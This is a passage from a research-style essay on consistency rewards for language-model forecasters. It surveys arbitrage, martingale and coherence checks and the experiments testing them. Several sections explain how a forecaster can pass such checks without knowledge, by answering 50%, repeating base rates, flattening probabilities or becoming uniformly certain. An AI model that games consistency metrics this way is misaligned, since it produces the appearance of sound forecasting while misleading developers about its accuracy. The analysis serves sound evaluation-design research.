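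The base-rate forecaster can pass this check too by answering one third for each candidate, which requires no knowledge of the candidates. A similar change works for any new check. To score the check, the designer must specify which combinations of answers are possible, and a forecaster that recognizes the same combinations can spread its probability evenly over them. Its answers then satisfy every rule the designer could derive from those combinations. The model learns something from the extra checks about which events exclude or imply one another, but nothing about which will happen.

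Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that meeting every constraint on a list adds little accuracy. They took forecasts from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and moved each set to the nearest one that satisfied all the constraints exactly. The squared error on negation fell from 0.047 to zero, but the Brier score improved only from 0.152 to 0.147, or 2.8%. They then gave GPT-5.1 the constraints and asked it to revise the forecasts without making arbitrary adjustments merely to force consistency. The revised forecasts met all the constraints to within numerical precision, but their Brier score was 4% worse than that of the original forecasts.

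### Consistency over time

The checks so far compare answers given at one moment. A designer could also compare forecasts of the same event made on different days. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning today, and tomorrow's poll is equally likely to raise this to 70% or lower it to 50%. The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts should equal today's forecast, and here both are 60%. If the forecaster expected tomorrow's forecast to average 65%, it would have reason to say 65% now.

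A sequence in which today's value always equals the expected next value is a martingale. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) takes the idea from the economist William Nordhaus, who called forecasts weakly efficient if each one is unbiased and makes use of the information in the earlier ones. For forecasts $Q_1,\ldots,Q_i$ of one event, the condition is

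$$\mathbb{E}[\,Q_{i+1}\mid Q_1,\ldots,Q_i\,]=Q_i .$$

The expected-evidence check is a one-step version of it, if $Q$ in that rule stands for the result of tomorrow's poll.

A forecast that never moves satisfies the condition perfectly, because tomorrow's forecast is certain to equal today's. This matters for a score that He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose for judging a language model's reasoning. They compare the belief a model expresses at the start of its reasoning, $b_{\text{prior}}$, with the one it expresses later, and fit the line

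$$\Delta b=\beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0+\epsilon ,$$

where $\Delta b$ is the change in belief and $\epsilon$ is the error. The slope $\beta_1$ is the score, and it should be zero. A positive slope means that beliefs which start high tend to rise further relative to those which start low, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They found positive slopes in 51 of the 54 settings in which a single model reasoned step by step.

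As a diagnosis of existing models, this is informative. He and colleagues also suggest converting the score into a training objective, and there the frozen forecast becomes a problem. If a model's last belief always equals its first, every $\Delta b$ is zero and so is the slope. A model could earn the ideal score by learning to reason at length without ever changing its mind. (If it also gives the same number to every question, the formula for the slope divides zero by zero, and the designer has to decide what that should earn.)

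The definition in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also fails to rule out empty answers. It requires a model's belief to stay stable, on average, as the model generates a series of answers to one question, and it conditions only on the question and the model's own earlier answers. A model that repeats its first belief meets this requirement from the start.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test that looks more demanding, because it compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty at a forecast of $\pi$ as $\pi(1-\pi)$. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both are heads. The forecast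 starts at 25%. If the tosses are heads then tails, it goes to 50% and then to 0, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement over the four possible results is 3/16, which is also the fall in uncertainty, from 0.25 × 0.75 to 0.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% too much movement on average. People who follow the news and overreact to it can therefore fail the test, while a constant forecast of 50% always passes. Until the event resolves, that forecast doesn't move and its uncertainty doesn't change. On resolution, it jumps by 0.5, a squared change of 0.25, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero. Movement equals the reduction in uncertainty whichever way the event turns out, even if 90% of such events happen. Augenblick and Rabin also note that a single sequence with a great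 deal of movement can be enough to reject correct updating, but one with very little never is.

A frozen forecast fails a check that specifies how much the news should move it. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares how much a model's forecast and human forecasts change after a news item. A model that never changed its forecast would differ from the human forecasters whenever they changed theirs. But human forecasts contain information about the world, so a reward based on them would no longer be a pure consistency reward.

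### How much can a designer check?

The number of possible worlds also limits these checks in practice. Andrews notes that a computer can find the best Dutch book in time that grows polynomially with the number of events and worlds, but thirty logically independent questions have $2^{30}$ worlds, more than a billion. Andrews and Sarkar keep the number small by dividing each day's stock return into four ranges, which gives four worlds for one day and 256 for four days.

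Adding events to the set can also raise the arbitrage profit, but never lower it. In one experiment, adding 16 questions about two stocks jointly to the questions about each stock separately raised the average profit by 0.0024, slightly more than the whole profit in the one-stock baseline. Forecasts that look nearly coherent on simple questions may therefore be much less coherent on combinations that nobody has asked about.

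No known method can quickly check every large set of probabilities for coherence. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), checking coherence in de Finetti's sense is equivalent to probabilistic satisfiability, a standard problem in computer science. That problem is NP-complete, which means that one can verify a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that currently lack them.

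*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short proof that testing coherence is at least as hard as satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem. If a forecaster assigns probability 1 to every statement in a list, its answers are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is satisfiability, so any general test of coherence would have to solve that too. With conditional probabilities, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete, if one constraint may combine probabilities that rest on different conditions.

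Practical systems therefore test small groups of questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* arranges such tests in a ladder, where level $k$ includes groups of at most $k$ statements that match a listed rule of inference. Level 2 pairs a statement with its negation or a paraphrase, and level 3 adds conjunctions and chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". The profit at level $k$ is the largest that an opponent can guarantee by betting within a single group. The paper's ladder theorem shows that this profit never falls as $k$ rises, and that it equals the full arbitrage profit once a group may include every statement.

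The work stays manageable for a fixed $k$, but grows quickly as $k$ increases. A thousand questions contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, before the rules of inference narrow them down. If opponents can make no profit from a forecaster at level $k$, it is safe from any opponent who bets within groups of that size, but may still lose to one who combines more questions. The constant 50% passes all of level 2. In the "but" example, any two of its three prices are compatible, and the contradiction appears only when all three are checked together.

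Checks on larger groups can miss a contradiction in the same way. Suppose exactly one of ten candidates will win, and the forecaster gives each a chance of 1/9. Any nine of these probabilities add up to 1, which is coherent, since the tenth candidate might have no chance. But all ten add up to 10/9, so an opponent who bets against every candidate can guarantee a profit of 1/90 per unit staked. A system limited to checking groups of nine would never find this contradiction.

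The theorem's author also predicted that training at one level would carry over to new cases at that level but not to the level above. After training at level 2, conjunctions behaved as predicted, but transitivity also improved, contrary to the prediction. The profit against coherent empty forecasters is zero at every level.

### Random checks and adversaries

Since a designer can't test everything, the choice of checks matters. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing several checks at random for each question, so that using a wide variety in training would take little compute. This works well against the lazy constant, which fails three of the ten checks. It has a 70% chance of passing one check drawn at random, but less than a 3% chance of passing ten independent draws.

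Random draws are less effective when violations are rare. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change the engine's evaluation. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, it changed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of 200,000 random positions. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest discrepancies. Against the strongest version they tested, this found up to nine times as many failures as random search.

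Paleka and colleagues suggested an adversary that would search forecasting questions in a similar way. Andrews suggests a second model that proposes new problems based on earlier penalties. He would also word each problem in several ways, so that the forecaster couldn't pass by recognizing a fixed phrase. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* has since trained a small network to play this role.

An adversary of this kind would immediately catch a forecaster that always answers 50%, probably using the double conditional check, where the loss is greatest on the logarithmic measure. It could also force the base-rate forecaster to learn which questions exclude or imply one another. But a coherent forecaster has no Dutch book to find, so a better search can't help. Similarly, a chess engine that rated every position a draw would pass the rotation and mirroring tests whichever positions were tested.

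Kato applies the same limit to calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If the possible worlds occurred with the weights behind a coherent forecast, events given 30% would happen 30% of the time. The answers and their logical relations can't exclude that possibility, so any test that rejected the forecaster would need other information. Kato's own method can only put a lower bound on a predictor's calibration error. The bound was above zero in all seven of his main tests on real predictors, but a bound of zero would mean only that the predictor's calibration was "not refuted".

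Searching for violations can even favor the less informative of two forecasters. Kato describes one that is always right about an event $A$, answering 0% or 100%, but always answers 50% about "not $A$". If $A$ happens half the time, its average Brier score over the two questions is 0.125. A forecaster that answers 50% to both scores a worse 0.25, but an adversary can guarantee a profit of 0.25 per unit staked against the first forecaster and nothing against the second. Training can bring the first forecaster's penalty to zero either by correcting its answer about "not $A$" to match its answer about $A$, or by replacing its answer about $A$ with 50%.

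An opponent with good evidence that $A$ was very likely could buy the second forecaster's 50-cent ticket on $A$ and expect to make money. But that profit isn't guaranteed in every world, so the bet is not a Dutch book, and the opponent can't collect until the outcome is known.

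## Does measured consistency show that a forecaster is good?

Among existing language models, the more consistent ones usually forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 events for each of 100 stock-date pairs. The events covered every way of grouping four ranges of the next day's return. The average arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures still had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

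Arbitrage profit also separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in profit by more than chance would explain, compared with 32 for the Brier score. One likely reason is that the Brier score depends partly on how the stocks moved, while the profit depends only on the models' answers.

Part of the agreement between coherence and accuracy is arithmetic. The least coherent model's answers were on average 0.2 away from the nearest coherent forecast. Replacing them with that forecast would lower the total squared error over the 14 questions by at least the square of that distance, 0.04, whatever the stock did. That is about 0.003 per question, roughly a seventh of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores. Memorization could also have contributed, because some models' training data ran past the test dates, and a model that had memorized the returns would do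 well on both measures, but the Brier scores suggest that no model had memorized much.

The narrow range of those scores also limits what we can conclude from the correlation. A uniform forecaster, which gives each of the four ranges 25%, scores 0.214 on these events whatever the stock does. That is better than the least accurate of the 15 models, and its arbitrage profit of zero would put it at the top of the consistency ranking. A forecaster that always used the frequencies of a bell curve (16%, 34%, 34% and 16%) would average 0.205 if returns followed the curve. Daily returns are hard to predict, so an informed forecaster had little room to do better than one that always gave good base rates.

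### Results on ordinary forecasting questions

Paleka and colleagues had earlier found a correlation between consistency and accuracy on a wider range of topics. They tested eight models, with and without written reasoning, on 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 from news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. The table shows how strongly each check's average arbitrage violation correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

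| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With a second measure of violations, which allows for noise in a forecaster's estimates, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The two conditional checks had the strongest correlations on both sets of questions, and a forecaster that always answers 50% fails both checks. That forecaster passes the negation check, whose correlation changed sign between the two sets. Checks that are harder to satisfy without knowledge may therefore be better indicators of accuracy, but too few forecasters were tested to settle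 this.

General ability explains some of the pattern, since more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that the models' Brier scores correlated with their error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, so they seem to give a developer a little information beyond an exam result.

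The analysis left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. Paleka and colleagues excluded them because a weak model that is bad at everything would strengthen the correlation and so favor their hypothesis. But the rule would also exclude a coherent forecaster with a badly mistaken view of the world, whose inclusion would weaken the correlation. The result therefore applies only to forecasters already known to do no worse than guessing, which nobody can check for questions about 2050.

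### Agreement within a single model

Consistency can also help to identify which of a model's answers are unreliable. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models invented problems whose exact answers he could calculate. In one, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. A model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate conversations, it also estimates the chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. These estimates should combine to give the direct answer, as the true values do:

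$$0.258\times 0.114+0.742\times 0.374=0.307 .$$

In every model, errors tended to be larger when the gap between the direct and combined answers was larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Direct answers with a large gap had on average two to five times the error of those with a small gap. He et al. similarly report that their martingale score predicts accuracy on problems with known answers.

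Potash points out that some of this relation is unavoidable. If two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. But two estimates that agree can both be wrong, so a small gap is only weak evidence of accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap in Potash's results, yet Gemini's average error was almost twice as large. Potash used only problems with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, because the answers would agree trivially if the true probability were near 0% or 100%.

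### Why the correlation fails as a target

These results come from models not specifically trained to give coherent probabilities. If such a model's separate answers agree, a likely explanation is that they draw on the same knowledge of the situation, which would also make them accurate. A consistency reward weakens that inference because training then favors agreement however the model reaches it. The model can reach it by repeating a base rate, which is much easier than learning how elections or stock markets work.

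Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, shows that the correlation between consistency and accuracy is easy to break. Feng tested 21 models on questions with fixed options, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund in a given text. The benchmark rewords, negates or combines the questions and scores how well the probabilities still fit together, out of 100. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9, and the more coherent ones tended to have better (lower) Brier scores, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

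Feng then ran a program that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. It scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than all 21 models, although its accuracy of 39.8% was no better than guessing. A developer who picked the most coherent of the 21 models would get one that is right 88% of the time, but would pick the program instead if it were included in the comparison.

The program isn't perfectly coherent. Given four options, it assigns each a probability of 1/4. If someone merges two of them, the merged option should get 1/2, but the program assigns 1/3 to each of the three options it now has. A slightly better program could avoid this error without reading the text, by keeping track of which options were merged.

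Even an informed model can approach the program's score without any training. Developers can adjust a model's temperature, a setting $T$ that makes its probabilities more or less extreme. It replaces each probability $P(y)$ with

$$\frac{P(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{z}P(z)^{1/T}} .$$

At $T=2$, answers of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%, and at $T=10$ they become about 55% and 45%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the coherence score approaches 89.4 as $T$ grows. Some flattening can help an overconfident model. The Brier score worsens when the flattening goes too far, but the coherence score may keep improving.

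Andrews and Sarkar's other experiments also suggest that a single model's consistency can change independently of its knowledge. When they put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt instead of asking them separately, GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit fell almost to the level that rounding would cause, even though the prompt contained no new information about the stock's past returns. The profit rose when they gave the model new information by naming the company and adding a recent headline about it. This matters because training changes one model over time, whereas most of the correlations above compare different models at one moment.

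### Coherent because certain

A low arbitrage profit can also come from a model that gives almost every statement a probability near 0 or 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports a measurement called E-A0, made on four models before the training experiments. Three are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the fourth is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from a different developer. The test used 600 groups of logically related statements, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers and others about invented things. A model's probability for a statement was the probability that its answer would start with "yes", divided by the total probability of starting with "yes" or "no", or the equivalent with "true" and "false".

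The median arbitrage profit was 0.024 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.000 for the middle one, 0.0001 for the largest and 0.019 for SmolLM3. The threshold for a negligible profit, fixed in advance, was 0.05. By that standard all four models were coherent, and the two larger Qwen models were almost perfectly coherent.

A later check on the same models measured how far each answer was from 50%, using the formula

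$$I(p)=1-\frac{H(p)}{H(0.5)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is highest at 50%. The paper calls $I(p)$ informativeness. It is 0 for an answer of 50%, 0.12 for 70%, 0.53 for 90%, 0.92 for 99% and 1 for complete certainty. The formula gives $p$ and $1-p$ the same score, so 10% also scores 0.53. Despite its name, informativeness measures only confidence, so a forecaster that is certain and wrong also scores 1.

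The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every type of question. Its 10th-percentile score was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to about 95% confidence. The smallest Qwen model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7, or about 81% to 95% confidence. So incoherence fell and confidence rose as the models grew, and the arbitrage profit alone can't show whether the larger models were more accurate or just more confident.

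A breakdown by subject suggests that much of the certainty was unfounded. On pairs that tested negation or paraphrase, the largest model's median profit was 0.000 for capitals but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. The maximum is 0.5, so the model often gave two incompatible answers with near certainty. Answering 50% to these questions would have been more honest and perfectly consistent. The problem did not show in the overall median, and neither did the smallest model's failures on negation.

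SmolLM3's informativeness, by contrast, was between 0.34 and 0.48 higher on real subjects than on invented ones for every main type of check, as one would expect from a model that is confident where it can know the answer and unsure where it can't. The paper therefore attributes the Qwen models' confidence to how their developer trained them, rather than to size alone. This is still a guess, because the paper tested only one model from outside the Qwen family. The test also excluded 27% of SmolLM3's results because the model gave too little probability to the permitted answers.

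Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found a similar effect in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, where they measured one model's confidence in different ways. When they asked the model how likely its answer was to be right, it nearly always gave a figure close to 100%. On questions that required two steps, the confidence in the whole answer should equal the product of the confidences in the steps. The stated confidences missed this by only 0.060 on average, because multiplying two numbers close to 100% gives another number close to 100%. Another method, which asks the model the same question 16 times and takes the share of matching answers as its confidence, missed by 0.257.

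Yet the method that looked less consistent was much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it assigned higher confidence to the correct one about 83% of the time, compared with 56% for the stated confidences and 50% for chance. The stated confidences did fail a different consistency check. If a question has only one correct answer, the confidences in all the different answers to it should add up to 1. The sum of the stated confidences was off by about 5 on average, because the model gave several incompatible answers and stated almost full confidence in each.

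### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution, and these examples show that a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is the match between probabilities and frequencies. A forecaster has resolution if it gives different probabilities to events that happen at different rates. Murphy separated the two in 1973, according to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013).

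To see how this works, we can group the questions by the forecaster's answer. Let $p_k$ be the answer in group $k$, $w_k$ the group's share of all questions, and $q_k$ the fraction of its questions that resolve yes. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. The average squared error within a group is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k).$$

The first term on the right is the error from stating the wrong probability for the group. The second would remain even if the forecaster stated the group's true frequency. With $\bar y$ as the fraction of all questions that resolve yes, the average of the second term over the groups is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the variance of the $q_k$. The whole score is therefore

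$$\text{Brier}=C-R+U .$$

The calibration error $C$ is the average of $(p_k-q_k)^2$ over the groups, weighted by each group's share $w_k$. The resolution $R$ is the variance of the $q_k$ with the same weights, and the uncertainty $U$ is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so the forecaster can't change it. It equals the score of a forecaster that always states the overall frequency. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls this "the score to beat". A forecaster beats it only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that a corresponding split exists for every strictly proper score. A score is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the only best strategy.

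Suppose there are 100 logically independent questions about whether particular candidates will win. Forty concern favorites, of whom 24 win, and sixty concern outsiders, of whom 6 win. Overall, 30% of the questions resolve yes, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An informed forecaster gives the favorites 60% and the outsiders 10%. Both numbers match the actual frequencies, so its calibration error is zero. Its resolution is

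$$0.4\times(0.6-0.3)^2+0.6\times(0.1-0.3)^2=0.06,$$

and its Brier score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15. The base-rate forecaster gives every candidate 30%. It is also perfectly calibrated, but all its answers fall in one group whose frequency equals the overall frequency, so it has no resolution and scores 0.21.

| Forecaster | Answer for favorites | Answer for outsiders | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
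|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Base-rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed, with the answers swapped | 10% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Certain at random | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row is for a forecaster that randomly picks half of the candidates in each category as certain winners, assuming the results match the average. Because the questions are logically independent, all five forecasters have an arbitrage profit of zero.

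The forecaster with swapped answers has as much resolution as the informed one, because it still separates favorites from outsiders. Someone who knew about the swap could recover the informed forecasts from its answers. The base-rate forecaster's answers don't distinguish between the candidates, so nobody could recover the informed forecasts from them. Poor calibration is therefore easier to repair than lost resolution, if some outcomes are available to show what needs repairing.

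### Telling honest ignorance from collapse

A single answer of 50% doesn't show whether a forecaster has collapsed, because 50% may be the best possible answer to that question. Detecting collapse requires looking at how the answers vary across many questions. The table lists measurements that can help and, for each, one type of bad forecaster it can detect and one it can miss.

| Measurement | Can expose | Can miss | Needs outcomes? |
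|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Certain at random | Base-rate | Yes |
| Resolution | Base-rate | Informed, with the answers swapped | Yes |
| Confidence in right answers compared with wrong ones | Certain of everything | Right order, but badly calibrated | Yes |
| Informativeness | Uniform | Certain at random | No |
| Spread of answers across questions | Base-rate | Certain at random | No |
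| Confidence on real compared with invented subjects | Certain of everything | Confident in a false story | No |
| Agreement between different wordings | Guesses that depend on the wording | Any forecaster with fixed answers | No |

If outcomes are available, a developer can use the Brier score and its components. A forecaster that lacks information about some questions, and reports that uncertainty, will still show resolution on a set that includes questions it has information about, while a collapsed forecaster will show almost none on any set. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated.

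The last four measurements still work for questions that will never resolve, and the spread of the answers is the closest substitute for resolution among them. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the variance of its answers equals its resolution, because each answer matches how often the event happens among the questions given that answer. The informed forecaster, for example, has a variance and a resolution of 0.06. But the forecaster that is certain at random has a variance of 0.25 and no resolution, and nobody can establish that a forecaster is calibrated without outcomes. A large spread is therefore little evidence of resolution, though a small spread is a warning if the questions ought to have different answers.

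Invented subjects give a more direct test because the model can't have learned anything about them. For a question about a country's population in 2050, the designer could replace the country's name with an invented one and remove any identifying details. An informed forecaster should then move toward a base rate. A uniform or base-rate forecaster would give the same answer as before, and one that is certain of everything would still be certain. But a forecaster with a false theory about the real country would also pass, because it too would become less confident without the name.

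Asking the same question in different ways can reveal confident guesses. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* compared the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with its answers to true-or-false questions in English. For 13% of the statements, the two probabilities differed by more than 50 percentage points, so an opponent could guarantee a profit of more than 0.25 per unit staked. Stable answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives every time it is asked, even if the wording changes, and tests for such errors with 15 further samples.

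None of these four measurements shows whether the forecaster favors the right side. Replacing every probability $p$ with $1-p$ would not change the forecaster's informativeness, the spread of its answers, its agreement across wordings, or the difference in its confidence between real and invented subjects. Choosing between the two versions requires information about the world, which for distant questions could come from the forecaster's record on similar questions that have already resolved. Using this record assumes that the forecaster treats near and distant questions alike, although it can tell them apart by their dates.

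## Does training on consistency alone collapse in practice?

Few researchers have both trained language models to be more consistent and checked whether the answers stayed informative. Some of their runs collapsed and others didn't. The clearest collapse was in E-A1, an experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that used arbitrage profit as a training penalty.

### An experiment with an arbitrage penalty

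E-A1 trained two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,000 steps each. The control version learned only from real-world facts with known answers, and its loss rewarded a high probability on the correct "yes" or "no". The second version received the same batches and the same loss, plus a penalty equal to the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting on two answers at a time. For a statement $S$ and its negation, that profit is

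$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,p(S)+p(\neg S)-1\,\big| .$$

For one statement asked in two formats, it is half the difference between the two probabilities. Each version had four runs with different random seeds.

The table gives averages over the four runs on material outside the training set. The chained questions state several comparisons in the prompt, such as "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C", and ask about another that follows from them.

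| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on a statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Mean profit across question formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on single facts | 0.553 | 0.862 | 0.789 |
| Accuracy on chained questions | 0.720 | 0.950 | 0.704 |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent about negation. The penalty cut that incoherence to about a hundredth of the control's level. But it lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on single facts and by 25 on chained questions, where the penalized model did slightly worse than before training.

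On chained questions, the four runs varied widely around their average score. Two scored no better than chance, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. A third scored 0.975, and the average implies that the fourth scored about 0.84.

### The two collapsed states

Probing the collapsed models revealed two kinds of failure. In one, the lazy constant forecaster, every probability was about 50%. In the other, which resembles the dogmatic forecaster, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and agreed with one another but not with the facts. Both bring the consistency penalty to zero.

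Accuracy on single facts held up better. Given the reported spread between runs, even the worst run must have been right about 70% of the time. A model that answers close to 50% on everything can still be accurate, because accuracy normally depends only on which side of 50% an answer falls. A model that gives 51% to true statements and 49% to false ones has perfect accuracy, but its Brier score is about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. E-A1 measured informativeness only through accuracy and these probes, so its results may understate how much information the collapsed models lost.

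The run that scored 0.975 on chained questions shows that collapse is avoidable. It also got 0.855 of the single facts right, about the same as the control, and halved the profit across formats. Its median profit on negation was 0.006, twice the average of the four runs, so at least one other run was more coherent on negation. A developer who kept only the run with the lowest profit on negation would therefore have discarded this one, even though it did best on chained questions.

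The penalized version in E-A1 also trained on known facts, so the experiment did not test a pure consistency reward. Half of the runs collapsed even though those facts continually trained the model to distinguish true statements from false ones. With a pure reward, nothing would oppose a drift toward 50% forecasts or toward consistent but false answers, so the risk of collapse is probably at least as high.

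Still, a consistency-only reward does not necessarily make every run collapse. The penalty stops changing the model once its answers agree, so a model that reaches agreement through small corrections would keep most of its original beliefs. In E-A1, training on facts kept changing the model and tended to make it less coherent, which may have left more inconsistency for the penalty to correct. The same paper's later experiments added an accuracy term for the statements in the bets, and most of those runs stayed informative.

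### Training without known answers

*From Drift to Coherence* comes closer to a pure consistency reward because it trains models to avoid expected drift in their beliefs (the martingale property) without using correct answers. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) had found that language models mostly satisfied this property over short runs of simulated coin tosses, but not over longer ones.

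The newer paper asks a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Training tries to make the model start where it would otherwise settle. The model first generates several sequences of answers, which give an average distribution $\hat p^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th answer ahead. The loss compares an earlier answer $k_1$ with a later one $k_2$, up to six answers ahead:

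$$H\big(\hat p^{(k_2)},\,\hat p^{(k_1)}\big)=H\big(\hat p^{(k_2)}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p^{(k_2)}\,\|\,\hat p^{(k_1)}\big).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the later distribution, and the second measures how far the earlier distribution is from it. Training treats the later distribution as a fixed target and changes only the earlier one. Without this restriction, the model could also lower the loss by becoming certain, which reduces the entropy term to zero. With the target fixed, the gradient is zero for a model that always gives every option the same probability and for one that is always certain of the same option.

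The paper measured informativeness, and neither of the two trained models collapsed. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B before training, when it was asked directly, with the trained model, whose prompt also included five of its own earlier answers. The Brier scores here sum the squared errors over all the options, so they aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
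|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.563 | 0.512 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.298 | 0.287 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 77.0% | 0.345 | 0.330 |

The chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than an incorrect one rose by 1 to 4 percentage points on all three tests for Llama, but fell by 1 to 3 points for the other model, OLMo-3-7B.

The training was very light, which probably explains much of this. It made two passes over data from 20 groups of answer sequences for Llama and 12 for OLMo, each built around a single question. The targets were also the model's own settled answers, which still reflected what it had learned in pretraining. So a little consistency training can leave a model's knowledge intact, but the experiment didn't test what happens when training continues until the model's consistency can improve no further.

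### Self-training in an artificial language

Two older studies increased consistency by training small models on their own text. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, taught 120 models an artificial language that could express only rankings of 200 items. The training texts came from simulated authors who were each consistent but disagreed with one another. After training on this mixture, some models violated transitivity in as many as one in five cases.

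Each model then went through four self-training runs of 600 steps. At every step, it generated texts from statements it had assigned a high probability of being true, and trained on the texts it rated most probable. In one group of models, the share of transitivity violations fell from about 15% to less than 4%.

However, this measure is stricter than de Finetti's definition of coherence. It uses a rule from fuzzy logic under which, if three statements can't all be true, the two lowest probabilities may add up to at most 1. Betz and Richardson give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 as an example of a violation. But these probabilities are coherent if exactly one statement is false, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% respectively of being the false one. A model could satisfy the stricter rule by answering 50% to everything or by becoming certain of one ranking, so fewer violations can mean less information or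 unjustified confidence.

Betz and Richardson tracked informativeness as the average of $(1-2p)^2$, which is 0 at 50% and 1 at complete certainty. It fell sharply at the start of self-training, then gradually rose even though the models received no new information. The fall was partly a correction, since most models had started out more confident than the split opinions in their training texts justified. Some of the rise may be legitimate, because a model can infer new comparisons from its other beliefs, but training a model on its own strongest beliefs can also simply reinforce them.

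Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, followed this with 240 runs of 300 steps each. They added four sentences from the original texts for every ten that a model had generated, so that it kept learning from its original source of information. Self-training again made the models more coherent. They measured informativeness by the average entropy of the answers, but could not test accuracy because the artificial world had no true ranking.

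### Consistency training on models with bad habits

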